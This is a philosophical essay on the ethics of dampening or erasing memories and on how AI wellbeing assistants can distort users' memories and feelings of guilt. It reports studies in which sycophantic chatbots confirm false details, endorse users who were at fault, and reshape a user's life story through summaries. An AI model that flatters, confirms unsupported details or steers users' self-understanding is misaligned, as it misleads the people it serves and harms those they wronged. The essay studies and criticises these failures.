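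In another version, the scientist remembers the talk accurately but wrongly concludes that he has no talent and takes a clerical job, when he only needed to prepare better. A chatbot that asked how many hours he had spent preparing could make his view of himself more truthful without changing anything he remembers.

### False memories from chatbots and edited photos

A chatbot can also make someone's picture of the past less truthful, and more directly than a drug can. The Council had to argue that a drug that dulls a witness's feelings about a murder might lead the witness to a false opinion of it. A chatbot can tell the witness that the murder was not so terrible, or falsely say that the killer wore a blue jacket.

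Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested false facts of this sort. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups. One group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A second group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot. A third talked to a generative chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone said yes to the camera, it told them they were right, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. The fourth group had no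 interview. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

| Group | False memories out of five, same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

Newspapers often repeat the figure of 36.4%, which is the average share of the five misleading items that people got wrong, not the share of people who were misled. Over the week, the generative chatbot's lead shrank from more than three times the no-interview group's score to less than twice, because people who had no interview made more mistakes of their own. But people in the chatbot group were still more confident in their false memories.

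The scripted chatbot did not do reliably worse than the survey, so the extra harm seems to come from the agreement and the added detail. This finding may still hold even though the technology of 2024 is long out of date, because a sycophantic model can agree with people without being told to. In ordinary use, the false detail would more often come from the user. For example, a man might wrongly say that his sister never called while he was ill, and the chatbot might agree and explain how abandoned he must have felt.

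In a later study from the same laboratory, *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), another 200 people had two minutes to look through 24 photographs. After a short game of Pac-Man, they saw a second set, in which AI had altered half the pictures for some groups. They then answered questions about the originals, such as whether a bride had been smiling. On the twelve questions about the altered pictures, people who had seen only originals gave an average of 2.3 false answers, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen edited versions and 4.6 for those who had seen AI videos made from the edited versions. The second set was labelled "AI-enhanced image", but nobody told the participants what had changed.

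In a third experiment summarised by MIT Media Lab, 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. A misleading summary produced false memories, and a chatbot that added false information to the discussion produced significantly more.

All three experiments tested memory of material that people had just seen. Memories of one's own life may be harder to change, but it is possible. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an older study in which participants were interviewed three times, using a fake photograph and guided imagination. Half of them came to remember, fully or partly, a childhood event that never happened.

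A chatbot can also protect a memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 mock witnesses watched an event. Ten minutes later, a third answered a chatbot's brief questions about it, a third answered a person's, and a third answered none. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled 56.7 correct details on average, compared with 38.2 for the group that had answered no questions, and did not make reliably more errors. The chatbot collected answers without confirming them. Dando and Adam attribute the benefit to practice, since recalling an event soon afterwards helps stabilise the memory.

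### Summaries that tidy a life

A wellbeing assistant is much more likely to restate people's own stories in neater words than to invent a detail such as a getaway car. Kim (2026), in *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, reports that in a Stanford study of companion chatbots, 36.3% of the chatbots' messages restated what the user had said in a more polished and confident form. Therapists do this too, but Kim points out that they then wait, while a chatbot reflects again. Kim also suspects that finding one's own word for a feeling helps to calm it, so even an accurate summary could deprive the user of that benefit if it comes too soon.

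Suppose the woman who snapped at her dying father writes that he asked for her the next morning, so maybe he had forgiven her. The assistant writes in its summary that she lost her patience once and that her father forgave her. Most of this is right, but the assistant left out the "maybe" and so recorded as fact what she most wants to be true.

If the assistant saves the summary, it may later treat the mistake as fact. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that memory software for AI agents turned casual, hedged remarks into flat statements, which the agents then acted on as if someone had verified them. Keeping the tentative wording helped, but adding an "unverified" tag did not. Kwon tested agents that grant requests for access, but an assistant that stored "her father forgave her" could likewise rely on that statement for months.

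She might also come to think the sentence was hers. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people who had used AI for part of a piece of writing were much worse at remembering which parts were their own, and they overestimated how well they remembered. An AI-assisted diary could therefore leave its owner unsure which thoughts she had at the time.

Tidying can also make a story more negative. Most of the older models in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) changed the framing of a text in about 15% of their summaries, and with product reviews they tended to play down the praise. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examines summaries of interviews in which people talked about subjects such as family trauma and falling in love. One summary attributed "hatred for white people" to a speaker who had expressed none. A person described that way would probably be angry and correct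 the mistake, but the woman with the dying father has much less reason to object to hers.

An assistant that writes whole memories can stray much further from the truth. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) checked 366 first-person anecdotes that ChatGPT had written about her life from a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day. Only 12 contained a scene confirmed by her memoirs, talks or other records, and 19 contradicted the records, some by giving her children she does not have. The other 335 could be true, since nobody writes everything down, but many put real people and employers into scenes that looked invented. Another AI did most of the checking, so the exact numbers are uncertain. When Renze gave newer models excerpts from her records, 83.3% of the scenes they wrote were still unconfirmed.

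### Leaving out the bad years

An assistant can also distort the past without saying anything false, by choosing what to bring up. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps loved ones reminisce together. It finds each person's most cherished moment and asks questions that make it more vivid, such as "How did you feel by the lake in Hakone?" People who use it presumably want this, and they know they are looking back at good times.

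The effect could be different when someone relies on an assistant as a record. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026), a review of AI tools for tracking one's emotions, counts 13 journaling systems and two that organise records of a person's life into graphs of memories or events. To spare a divorced woman pain, such a tool might show her pictures and diary entries from her marriage every week, but never the entries about the nights her husband did not come home. Everything she saw would be genuine, but if practice strengthens memories, as Dando and Adam argue, the memories it shows her would probably stay fresh while those of the bad nights faded. If her ex-husband then asked to come back, she would be deciding with a false idea of the marriage.

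### What a truthfulness standard forbids

Erler does not discuss assistants, but his account suggests that an assistant should not leave its user with a false belief about the gist of something important in their past, unless the user has knowingly chosen this.

The standard forbids an assistant from confirming details without evidence, as the police chatbot did, from presenting invented scenes as memories, and from storing guesses as facts. A general warning that the assistant makes mistakes would not excuse any of this, because the user still could not tell which details were false. If the divorced woman asks what her diary contains about a certain winter, the assistant may not leave out the worst entries and let her think she has seen them all.

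Disclosure helps more when the user can get the original back. An edited photo, a tidied summary or a hidden diary entry is acceptable if the user knows what the assistant changed and can undo it. The notice has to be specific. In the photo experiment, people knew that AI had enhanced the pictures and still misremembered the originals. The experiment had no unlabelled group, so we can't tell whether the label helped a little.

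Disclosure can sometimes spoil the relief, since a message about six hidden photos tempts people to look for them. Erler expects the same problem with erasure, because people who know they have erased something will want to find out what it was. The woman could avoid much of this by choosing in advance, for example by asking to see nothing from her marriage until the summer. Erler defends only people who freely choose to forget, so his defence doesn't cover a company that hides the bad years by default. But an assistant doesn't have to tell her every time it leaves something unmentioned. Erler thinks we sometimes owe it to people not to remind them of a painful experience, and an assistant that doesn't mention the divorce on her birthday has not misled her about it.

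How much an event mattered is harder to judge than what happened. A chatbot that told the murder witness that the murder was not so terrible would be plainly wrong. But the scientist's bad talk may have mattered less than he thinks, and no record can settle that. An assistant may suggest this to him as long as it presents the idea as one way of seeing the talk and gives him something to check, such as whether any of his critics has mentioned the talk since.

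## Fitting emotions and what we owe to others

If the scientist stops caring about his bad talk, hardly anyone else loses anything. It would be different if he had spent the talk mocking a student, who then left the field. He might remember every word correctly, agree that it was cruel, and feel nothing. He would have no false belief about what he did, but the student could still complain that he ought to mind.

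A feeling is fitting when it matches what happened, as guilt matches a real wrong and grief a real loss. Even the right kind of feeling can be too strong or last too long. We don't owe other people every fitting feeling, since someone who doesn't laugh at a good joke wrongs nobody. We owe a feeling only if someone else has a claim on it, and guilt is the clearest example. Guilt leads people to apologise, pay for the damage and take more care next time, so the victim has a practical interest in it. Most victims also want the person who hurt them to care about the harm, and can feel insulted again if that person pays compensation but plainly doesn't care.

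Grief is a harder case, because the dead gain nothing from it. But if a man took a pill on the morning of his wife's funeral and spent the day in high spirits, her sister might fairly feel that he had let his wife down. The President's Council on Bioethics suspected that people who never felt a loss had "loved feebly". For testimony, a community needs the witness's memory and not his pain, but keeping the memory vivid enough to describe will often make him suffer.

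### The duty to remember

The Council argues that a person's memory is also part of the society they live in. Its main example is the Holocaust. A drug that dulled a survivor's memories might well improve that survivor's life, but if most survivors took it, humanity would lose the force of a memory it badly needs. The Council asks whether people who suffer evil have a duty to bear witness so that others do not forget. It adds that, on a smaller scale, people who remember being embarrassed sympathise with others who are embarrassed, and people who have lost someone they loved can feel for the newly bereaved.

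The obvious objection is that this makes the victims suffer twice. The Council accepts much of this objection. It says that nobody should force survivors to endure their memories for the benefit of the rest of us, and that the obligation to remember falls disproportionately, perhaps even unfairly, on them. It answers that other people must help survivors carry the memory. It considers whether giving them a drug could be one way to help, but fears that this would be false solidarity, because it excuses everyone else from suffering alongside them.

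This answer does not remove the unfairness. A survivor who wakes up screaming every night may get little relief from her neighbours' compassion, and they could both listen to her and pay for her treatment. The Council also moves quickly from what a community must remember to what one person must feel. Schools, archives and recordings can preserve much of what the community must remember. A survivor who took a drug that dampened her memories without erasing them could still say what happened in the camp, though perhaps in a flat voice that moved her listeners less.

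Kolber agrees that people can have duties to remember and thinks such duties are common. We blame people who forget an anniversary or a tax return, and courts sometimes punish parents who forget a child in a hot car. Perhaps we are really blaming them for earlier carelessness, such as not writing the date down. If so, drugs that let people choose what to remember would make them responsible for more of what they forget.

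But Kolber thinks the Council overestimates how strong these duties are, especially for what he calls "homage" memories, which people keep out of respect and not because anyone needs the information. Remembering someone honours them only if the person remembering has chosen to keep the memory. A man who remembers his dead comrades only because stress hormones fixed the scene in his brain, or because the law denies him the drug, is not honouring them. The mother who watched her two sons die and wanted to keep every detail was honouring them, and the chance to refuse a pill would only make that clearer.

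This argument works well against a ban but less well as an account of grief. A widow does not choose to cry when she finds her husband's glasses, and nobody thinks less of her tears for that. Taking a pill early would also remove the chance to embrace a painful memory years later, and Kolber concedes in a footnote that someone may come to do this even if he at first kept the memory only because he had no choice.

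Liao and Sandberg think people should be free to change a memory unless doing so would cause harm or violate a duty to keep it. In *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu give two examples of memories that serve as evidence for the whole world: Neil Armstrong's memory of landing on the moon and a Holocaust victim's memory of what happened to him. They suggest that there may be a duty to keep such memories unless they are very traumatic. That exception would release most of the survivors whose testimony the Council was worried about from this duty, but not Armstrong.

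### Witnesses and the law

The duty is stronger when a memory could protect someone. Kolber imagines a bystander who alone saw the face of a serial rapist leaving his latest victim's home. Nearly everyone would agree that the bystander should keep the memory, however upsetting, if it could help convict the man. If only the victim saw his face, we might still expect her to wait an hour for a police sketch artist before taking a drug like propranolol to dampen the memory. It is much less clear that she must wait more than six hours, by which time the drug might no longer work.

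American law already covers some of these cases. In 1892 a court in Maine held that getting a witness drunk to keep him from testifying is obstruction of justice, and giving a witness a memory-dampening drug for the same purpose would presumably count too. A robbery victim who takes a strong dampening drug for his own relief might also be guilty of obstruction, because some courts ask only whether a person could foresee that his act would impede justice. Kolber doubts that a prosecutor would bring such a case.

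Kolber would address the loss of evidence with narrow rules rather than general restrictions on the drug. Legislators could extend the obstruction laws somewhat, or require doctors to ask certain questions before prescribing and perhaps to alert the authorities when dampening a memory might endanger someone's life. If a witness whose memory was dampened describes a killing in an oddly calm voice, an expert can explain this to the jury. Kolber also cites the psychiatrist Roger Pitman, who compares dampening to giving morphine to a crime victim in severe pain, which doctors do even though it can interfere with her memory.

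A chatbot can avoid much of this conflict because comfort does not have to come within six hours. If a woman writes that a man has just attacked her on her way home, the assistant can first ask whether she is safe and whether she needs a doctor. It can then offer her the chance to write down what she saw, in her own words, before they talk about how she feels. As long as the assistant does not suggest or confirm any details, writing may also help her remember the attack, as early questions helped Dando and Adam's mock witnesses.

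### When everyone forgets

Lavazza (2015) argues in *Erasing traumatic memories* that society's interests can sometimes outweigh a person's freedom to change their own memory. He finds John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they like unless they harm others, too weak because some choices do little harm individually but serious harm when many people make them. He calls these cumulative harms composition effects and compares them to the effects of choosing a baby's sex. One couple choosing a boy makes little difference, but if most couples do it, many of the boys will never find wives.

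Suppose crime victims routinely erased their memories of the crime. More offenders would go free, people would notice how rarely victims testified, and some who now obey the law out of fear would risk committing crimes. The victims would then live in a more dangerous place and have less control over their lives. Lavazza concludes that unlimited freedom to forget can destroy the conditions that make people free. He applies the same reasoning to the Holocaust. One survivor who chose to forget would have done no harm, but it would be disastrous if all of them did. He suggests allowing treatment for those who suffer most, or asking enough survivors to volunteer to remember.

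His most detailed example is a society in which most women suffer violence at home and anyone who protests becomes an outcast. Some women eventually find their lives so unbearable that they rebel, which sometimes brings change. Now someone invents a harmless pill that erases the memory of the abuse. Each woman has a good reason to take it. But fewer of them will protest, and the men may become more violent if the women don't seem to be suffering much.

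This is a weak argument for withholding the pill. Withholding it would keep thousands of women in misery in the hope that some will revolt, and Lavazza admits that a revolt may make things worse. The example also depends on the pill erasing memories. A woman with a dampened memory would still know what her husband did, and might find it easier to leave if she were less terrified of him. Lavazza offers no data, and he grants that his broader scenarios would justify limits only in extreme cases.

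Still, he is right that the number of people involved matters. Zawadzki (2023) also argues that the ethics of changing a memory depends on the society the person lives in. This point applies even more to a chatbot than to a pill. Doctors prescribe to one patient at a time, but a developer who makes a model slightly more likely to excuse people changes it for all its users at once, and no single user could notice the result.

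### Guilt and moral responsibility

The Council also worried about people who cause suffering. It held that justice and forgiveness would both be impossible without memory, because everyone would have forgotten the wrong. A drug that numbed the conscience would spare wrongdoers the self-reproach that torments Lady Macbeth. A criminal might take it between crimes, and an army might give it to soldiers who had killed and would have to kill again. An attacker might want his victim to take it so that she felt less wronged.

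Kolber thinks this is worth studying for any new drug but doesn't justify banning one. War is terrible partly because it traumatises survivors, so treating their trauma makes war a little less terrible, which is good. Doctors already treat soldiers' physical wounds, and nobody objects that this makes war more acceptable. People also drink to forget, and we don't ban alcohol to keep them compassionate.

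The comparison with wounds works for a soldier's nightmares but not for his remorse. Unlike a broken leg, his remorse is a response to what he did. If he shot a child at a checkpoint because he didn't bother to check who was in the car, remorse may make him check the next car.

Dampening can also make victims less able to forgive. Liao and colleagues describe a man who receives a dampening treatment after a drunk driver hits him. When the driver later asks for forgiveness, he may give it too easily. They hold that forgiving means overcoming resentment for the sake of one's values, and he has little resentment left to overcome. Lavazza (2018), in *Memory-Modulation*, makes a similar point about Erler's bullied schoolgirl. On this view, forgiving is a conscious process of dealing with what the bullies did, and she has not gone through it if a drug has merely stopped her from minding.

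### What flattery does to apologies

The Council could only guess whether easing people's guilt would make them less willing to put things right. Experiments with chatbots now give some evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models approved of the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. Those models, which included GPT-4o, are no longer current, so today's figure may differ.

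The researchers then tested how such approval affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels taken from the forum, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table gives the difference that endorsement made, with 95% confidence intervals.

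| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined quarrel, adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effect was smallest for real quarrels, where people already had their own view of what had happened, but one conversation with a flattering chatbot still left them feeling about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain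 the effect.

People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more, and in both the live chat and the experiment on wording said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. That stated intention is the evidence for the "dependence" in the title, and it is weak because nobody checked whether participants did come back. But developers who train on users' approval would be rewarding the replies that made people less likely to apologise.

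A more serious problem is that the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much the flattery reduced people's willingness to apologise and how much the criticism increased it. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. In the live chats, the researchers also had only the participant's side. Some participants may have been in the right, and their being less willing to apologise could be reasonable.

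Whether the reply approved of what people had done affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make repairs, while warm wording had no measurable effect on either. An assistant may therefore be able to comfort someone who did wrong without weakening their wish to make amends, as long as it does not excuse the wrong. This is less certain because Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which mindfulness meditation reduced both guilt and efforts to make amends. Becoming calm may leave the victim worse off even if nobody says anything false.

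### The driver and the cyclist

Suppose a woman driving home on a wet evening glances at her satnav as she turns left across a cycle lane. She hits a cyclist who has no lights on, breaking his wrist and collarbone. She stops, calls an ambulance and waits with him. Three weeks later she hardly sleeps, hears the impact whenever she shuts her eyes, and has decided she is the sort of person who kills people. At midnight she asks an assistant to tell her it was not her fault.

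The assistant could tell her that accidents happen, that nobody could have seen a cyclist without lights, and that she must stop punishing herself. She might sleep that night, but she knows she looked away, so the comfort will last only until she thinks about it. If she does believe the assistant, she may never ask how the cyclist is, may dispute his claim for the bicycle, and may keep looking at the satnav in traffic. A reply that simply confirmed she was at fault would be right about the glance but no better overall, because it would leave her falsely believing that she is a killer.

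If she hints that she might hurt herself, the assistant should help her reach someone who can keep her safe before discussing fault. Otherwise it can take her thoughts one at a time. She looked away while turning, which was a mistake. She also keeps thinking that he would be fine if she had left work five minutes later, which is true, but leaving on time was not wrong. She thinks she has ruined his life, but she has not found out how he is. The missing lights may reduce her share of the blame, though they don't cancel it, and the assistant has only her word that they were missing.

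A reply might be: "I can't say that none of it was your fault, because you told me you looked down as you turned. But that was a moment's inattention, and you didn't mean him any harm. You stopped, you got help and you stayed. Do you know how he is doing?" This corrects her belief that she is a killer but still acknowledges her mistake. The final question also brings the cyclist back into the conversation, whereas the flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments tended to leave the other person out.

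Still hearing the impact is a symptom, not a judgement about what she did, so treating it doesn't deprive the cyclist of anything they are owed. If it continues, she should see a doctor, and the assistant can tell her so.

The injured cyclist has a claim on some of what the driver feels. He can expect her to admit what she did, help him get compensation, and drive more carefully, but he gains nothing from her lying awake. The assistant can help her work out what to do, for example by suggesting that she set the satnav before she starts the car. It should be more careful about an apology, because she may need to speak to her insurer or a lawyer before she writes anything about fault, and the cyclist may not want to hear from her. If she writes mainly for his reassurance, she is also asking the person she injured to look after her.

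Suppose instead that a dashcam shows the cyclist shooting out from behind a parked van, too late for any driver to stop. Then it was not her fault, and the assistant should tell her that the recording suggests this. She will probably still feel worse than a passer-by who saw the same thing. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this feeling agent-regret, and we would find it strange if a driver had none. The assistant can tell her that she did nothing wrong without trying to talk her out of being sorry that it was her car.

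### Whether an assistant has standing to judge guilt

Some people will object that a chatbot should not decide how guilty anyone should feel. The assistant has heard only the driver's account, given at midnight when she had barely slept, and it has never seen the junction. These limits are as good a reason not to tell her "It was not your fault" as they are not to condemn her. Avoiding the subject does not solve the problem, since people often read neutral replies as approval. The assistant can tell her what follows from the facts she has given and what it cannot know.

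The objection may instead be that a chatbot lacks the authority to blame her. The cyclist can forgive her and a court can fine her, but a chatbot has never injured anyone while driving and had to face them afterwards. It would be absurd for it to scold her, and it should not. But pointing out that drivers should look where they are turning takes no special authority. And if the chatbot has no standing to blame her, it cannot forgive her on the cyclist's behalf either, which is close to what she is asking for.

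The objection is stronger when people disagree about what is wrong. Cheng and colleagues used Reddit votes to decide who was at fault and tested only Americans, and they warn that other cultures may judge such quarrels differently. A woman who feels guilty for moving abroad while her parents grow old will get different answers from her aunts and her colleagues. A company should not settle that question for all its users. The assistant would do better to help her think through what her parents need and what she has promised them, and let her judge whether she has done wrong. The driver's case is easier because hardly anyone thinks it is fine to look away while turning.

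Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose rules for assistants that fit both cases. They separate empathic support from endorsement, so an assistant can express sympathy for the driver's distress without agreeing that she did nothing wrong. They also point out that training a model mainly to satisfy its user largely ignores the effects on other people. The cyclist, for example, doesn't rate the reply. When the assistant disagrees with its user, they want it to give reasons, and they want the user to be able to overrule it. If the driver says that she can't talk about fault tonight, the assistant can drop the subject and keep her company until she is ready to sleep, but it still should not tell her that she was blameless.

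## Authenticity and changes to the self

The driver owes the cyclist some remorse. She may also owe it to herself, because if she could hurt someone and feel nothing, she might no longer really be herself. The President's Council on Bioethics had this worry about Lady Macbeth, who pressed her husband to murder King Duncan and then could not bear the guilt. The Council wrote that if her guilt were cured, she would remain a murderess "but not the conscience-stricken being even she could not help but be".

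The philosopher David DeGrazia objected that the Council never made clear what it meant by identity. The word can mean numerical identity, which is being the same individual. If Lady Macbeth forgot the murder, she would still be the same individual, and the police could still arrest her for it. The word can also mean narrative identity, a person's own continuing story of who they are and how they became that way. Dampening or erasing a memory can change that story, so only narrative identity is at stake.

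Changing one's story is not wrong in itself. A thief who comes to hate stealing has changed a great deal, and most of us are glad. Anyone who objects to what Lady Macbeth does therefore has to explain how her change differs from the thief's. Philosophers usually say that she is no longer authentic, but they disagree about what authenticity means.

### Four accounts of authenticity

One account of authenticity comes from Harry Frankfurt's work on wholeheartedness, although he does not seem to use the word "authenticity". People have desires about their own desires. For example, a man may want a drink and also wish he didn't want one. On this account, he is authentic when he acts on a desire he is glad to have and is not ambivalent about. It doesn't matter where the desire came from or whether it rests on a mistake.

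Existentialists hold that people create themselves through their choices and live authentically if they choose honestly and take responsibility for the result. DeGrazia's version, the most exact, requires a person to be honest, to act on a preference of her own, and to have that preference because she identifies with it. She must not identify with it mainly because of influences she would find alienating if she thought about them carefully. A woman who joined a sect after weeks without proper sleep might embrace it wholeheartedly and still fail DeGrazia's test because of how the sect won her over.

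*Does memory modification threaten our authenticity?* (Erler, 2011) defends the idea of a true self, by which Erler means the features that do most to shape a person's life, such as their temperament, tastes, self-image and moral commitments. These can change, so the true self is not a fixed essence. It can also include features the person rejects. Erler imagines Oscar, a gay man who is ashamed of being gay and spends ten years in therapy trying to change his orientation before an experimental drug succeeds. On DeGrazia's view, being gay was never part of who Oscar was, because he never identified with it. Erler finds this implausible, and he seems to be right, since being gay had shaped Oscar's life throughout those years.

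Erler treats authenticity as a virtue, which people show when they stay true to themselves in circumstances where doing so is valuable for its own sake. He does not conclude that everyone must preserve their true self. Oscar has changed his true self, but he has not necessarily done anything inauthentic.

Leuenberger thinks that how people change matters more for authenticity than what changes. If a hypnotist makes you dislike apples, your dislike is inauthentic, even if apples were never important to who you are. In her view, people live authentically when they act in line with a story about themselves that is sustainable and well defined. A sustainable story fits the facts without constant excuses, unlike that of a woman who considers herself helpful but refuses every request for help. A well-defined story rests on what the person does. A man who has written nothing but says he would have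 been a great novelist with better luck leaves it unclear who he is. Ordinary forgetting and small mistakes don't make a story unsustainable or poorly defined.

### Lady Macbeth, Liz, Carl and Solomon

Erler compares his account with Frankfurt's and the existentialists' by applying all three to people who have changed their memories. One version of Lady Macbeth erases the murder from her memory, and another remembers it but takes propranolol and no longer feels guilty. Liz, the bullied pupil, dampens her memories of school and forgives the bullies, although they have never apologised.

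Carl suffered years of physical and sexual abuse, came to hate everyone and turned to crime. He is in prison for shooting a policeman during a robbery. Psychiatrists offer him parole if he lets them erase and replace his memories of the abuse and of his worst crimes, and he agrees. Solomon, a journalist, takes a drug that improves his memory. He used to be confident, but now he feels worthless because he can't forget even his smallest failures.

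Erler assumes that everyone except Solomon is wholehearted about the change and meets DeGrazia's conditions for a free choice. The table shows whether each person ends up living inauthentically.

| Person | Frankfurt's account | Existentialist account | Erler's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lady Macbeth, murder erased | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lady Macbeth, guilt dampened | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Liz | No | No | Yes |
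| Carl | No | Yes | Yes |
| Solomon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Solomon is the easy case. He does not endorse his new feelings and has done nothing to deserve them. His choice to take the drug was authentic, though, and the harm is a side effect that a better drug might avoid. Erler adds that the harm could even be worth accepting, for example if the drug let Solomon testify about a civil war at an international trial.

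Carl and the forgetful Lady Macbeth both deceive themselves. She believes she had no part in the murder, and he believes he has never done anyone much harm. Existentialists can object to this because they require honesty. Frankfurt's account gives no grounds for objecting, since both wholeheartedly wanted to be deceived. Erler would allow Carl to erase his memories of the abuse if nothing else relieved his suffering, but thinks Carl has a reason to remember his crimes and may owe it to his victim to remember them.

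If Lady Macbeth took propranolol to dull her guilt, she would still know who killed Duncan. Erler would consider her inauthentic because she was disposed to feel guilty, had good reason to, and deliberately stopped herself. An assassin who had never felt any guilt would be callous, but Erler would not call him inauthentic. An existentialist might instead say that Lady Macbeth deceives herself about how wrong the murder was, but that explanation assumes there are objective moral facts, which not every existentialist accepts.

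Liz's case is the only one that is objectionable on Erler's account alone. Her friend Sonya was treated much the same way at school, shrugged it off, and now goes to the reunions. Erler thinks Sonya's forgiveness and Liz's resentment are both reasonable, so Liz does not come to believe anything false when she forgives. He still objects because she gives up her own reasonable response for someone else's without a compelling reason. He does not claim this settles what she should do, since the gain in her wellbeing may outweigh his objection. But he suggests that doctors might discourage or even refuse requests like hers.

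On Erler's account, all five lives are inauthentic, and he counts this in the account's favour. This will persuade only people who already feel that Liz is being untrue to herself. Anyone who thinks she is just letting go of an old grudge will count the verdict against it.

Leuenberger is less worried about dampening. If Liz still knows what the other girls did and how she felt at the time, her story remains accurate and her authenticity probably survives. Erasure would do more damage, and the damage would be worse the longer she waited. If she had already founded a campaign against bullying, she might still care about it but no longer know why. Leuenberger also thinks that people may lose more by erasing something they did than something they suffered, because our actions show what we value and what we are capable of. By that standard, Lady Macbeth would lose more than Liz.

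Leuenberger's conditions seem to allow Lady Macbeth to dampen her guilt, as long as she admits what the murder shows about her. If she can stay calm only by believing that she is a gentle person and that her guest's death was bad luck, her story about herself is not sustainable.

### Must bad people stay as they are?

Leuenberger objects to every view that judges a change by what it preserves, because if authenticity means keeping one's character, a cruel man ought to stay cruel. Research suggests that ordinary people avoid this problem by assuming that everyone is good deep down. When someone improves, they say that the true self has emerged, and they treat the person's faults as less central. The psychologist Nina Strohminger and colleagues have pointed out that, under this assumption, what counts as someone's true self depends on the values of whoever is judging, and no amount of bad behaviour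 could prove the judge wrong.

Erler can answer the objection without assuming that people are good deep down. He says an irritable man who learns to control his temper has changed his true self for the better, rather than uncovered a patient self that was there all along. The change is not inauthentic, because there was nothing valuable about the temper. But this means we must know which traits are worth keeping before we can call any change inauthentic. If two people disagree about whether Liz's resentment is worth keeping, appealing to authenticity will not help them resolve it. A wellbeing assistant that followed Erler's account would have to make such judgements about every user.

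Leuenberger's account avoids most of this. A cruel man who admits that he is cruel may be living authentically, but the account gives him no reason to stay cruel. A developer could check whether users know what influenced them without ranking their characters.

Her account also gives some protection against pressure to conform, which is part of what bothers Erler about Liz. Leuenberger imagines a shy man who uses a drug or implant to become outgoing because employers prefer outgoing people. His new confidence may be real, but his story is inaccurate if he doesn't admit that he gave in to pressure, and it is unclear who he is if he would never have used the treatment without that pressure. She adds that such treatments can put the burden of change on him when it might be better for the employers to change. The same could be true of Liz if she took the drug only because all of her friends had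 moved on.

### Dampening as authorship

The Council feared that people who edited their memories would falsify their own lives. The philosopher David Wasserman claims that dampening can instead strengthen people's authorship of their lives. He discusses General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda in 1994 and warned his superiors that a genocide was coming. They ignored him and cut his force, and he had to watch the killing. The memories later drove him into a deep depression, and he attempted suicide. Wasserman doubts that the general's life story would lose its meaning if a few of the worst scenes became less clear.

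Memory dampening could give some people more authorship of their lives. A man who can't stop picturing dead children has little say in how large a part those images play in the rest of his life. Leuenberger describes a milder example, a woman who thinks of herself as helpful but whose PTSD leaves her too exhausted to help anyone. If treatment restored her energy, she could become the person she already takes herself to be. She might also find it easier to face what happened to her, which would make her understanding of her own life more accurate.

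Another of Wasserman's arguments applies directly to Liz. People who witness the same disaster feel very different degrees of distress, and most of these reactions are appropriate, so it is hard to see why someone at the painful end of the range should not move towards the milder end. Like Kolber, he suspects that critics simply prefer whatever comes naturally. Erler can reply that Liz's sensitivity is valuable and belongs to her. This may be a reason for her to hesitate, but it is a poor reason for anyone else to stop her, and it would be weaker still in the case of someone suffering as much as Dallaire.

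But dampening can only strengthen people's authorship of their own lives if they decide for themselves what to change. Someone who discusses their life with an AI assistant every evening may find it hard to tell which changes were their own idea.

### When an assistant slowly changes the story

Suppose a man of fifty has run his father's hardware shop since he was nineteen, when he turned down a place at music college. He has always seen this as keeping a promise, though he sometimes misses the cello. He starts writing to a journaling assistant every evening, and it ends each reply with a short summary. When he writes "I stayed because Dad needed me," the summary reads "You put your own needs aside again." None of the summaries is plainly false. A year later he tells his sister that the family used him, and he puts the shop up for sale.

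On Frankfurt's account, he is authentic if he is wholehearted about this. But the assistant may have produced his certainty along with the new story, so his approval of the change is weak evidence that it was really his.

DeGrazia's test depends on what the man would think if he looked carefully at how he came to change his mind. He might compare the summaries with what he wrote, learn that the app tells thousands of people that they neglect their own needs, and feel that someone had attributed thoughts to him that weren't his. Or he might say that the app helped him admit something he had always been too loyal to say. It seems right to leave that judgement to him, but he can't make it unless he knows what the assistant did.

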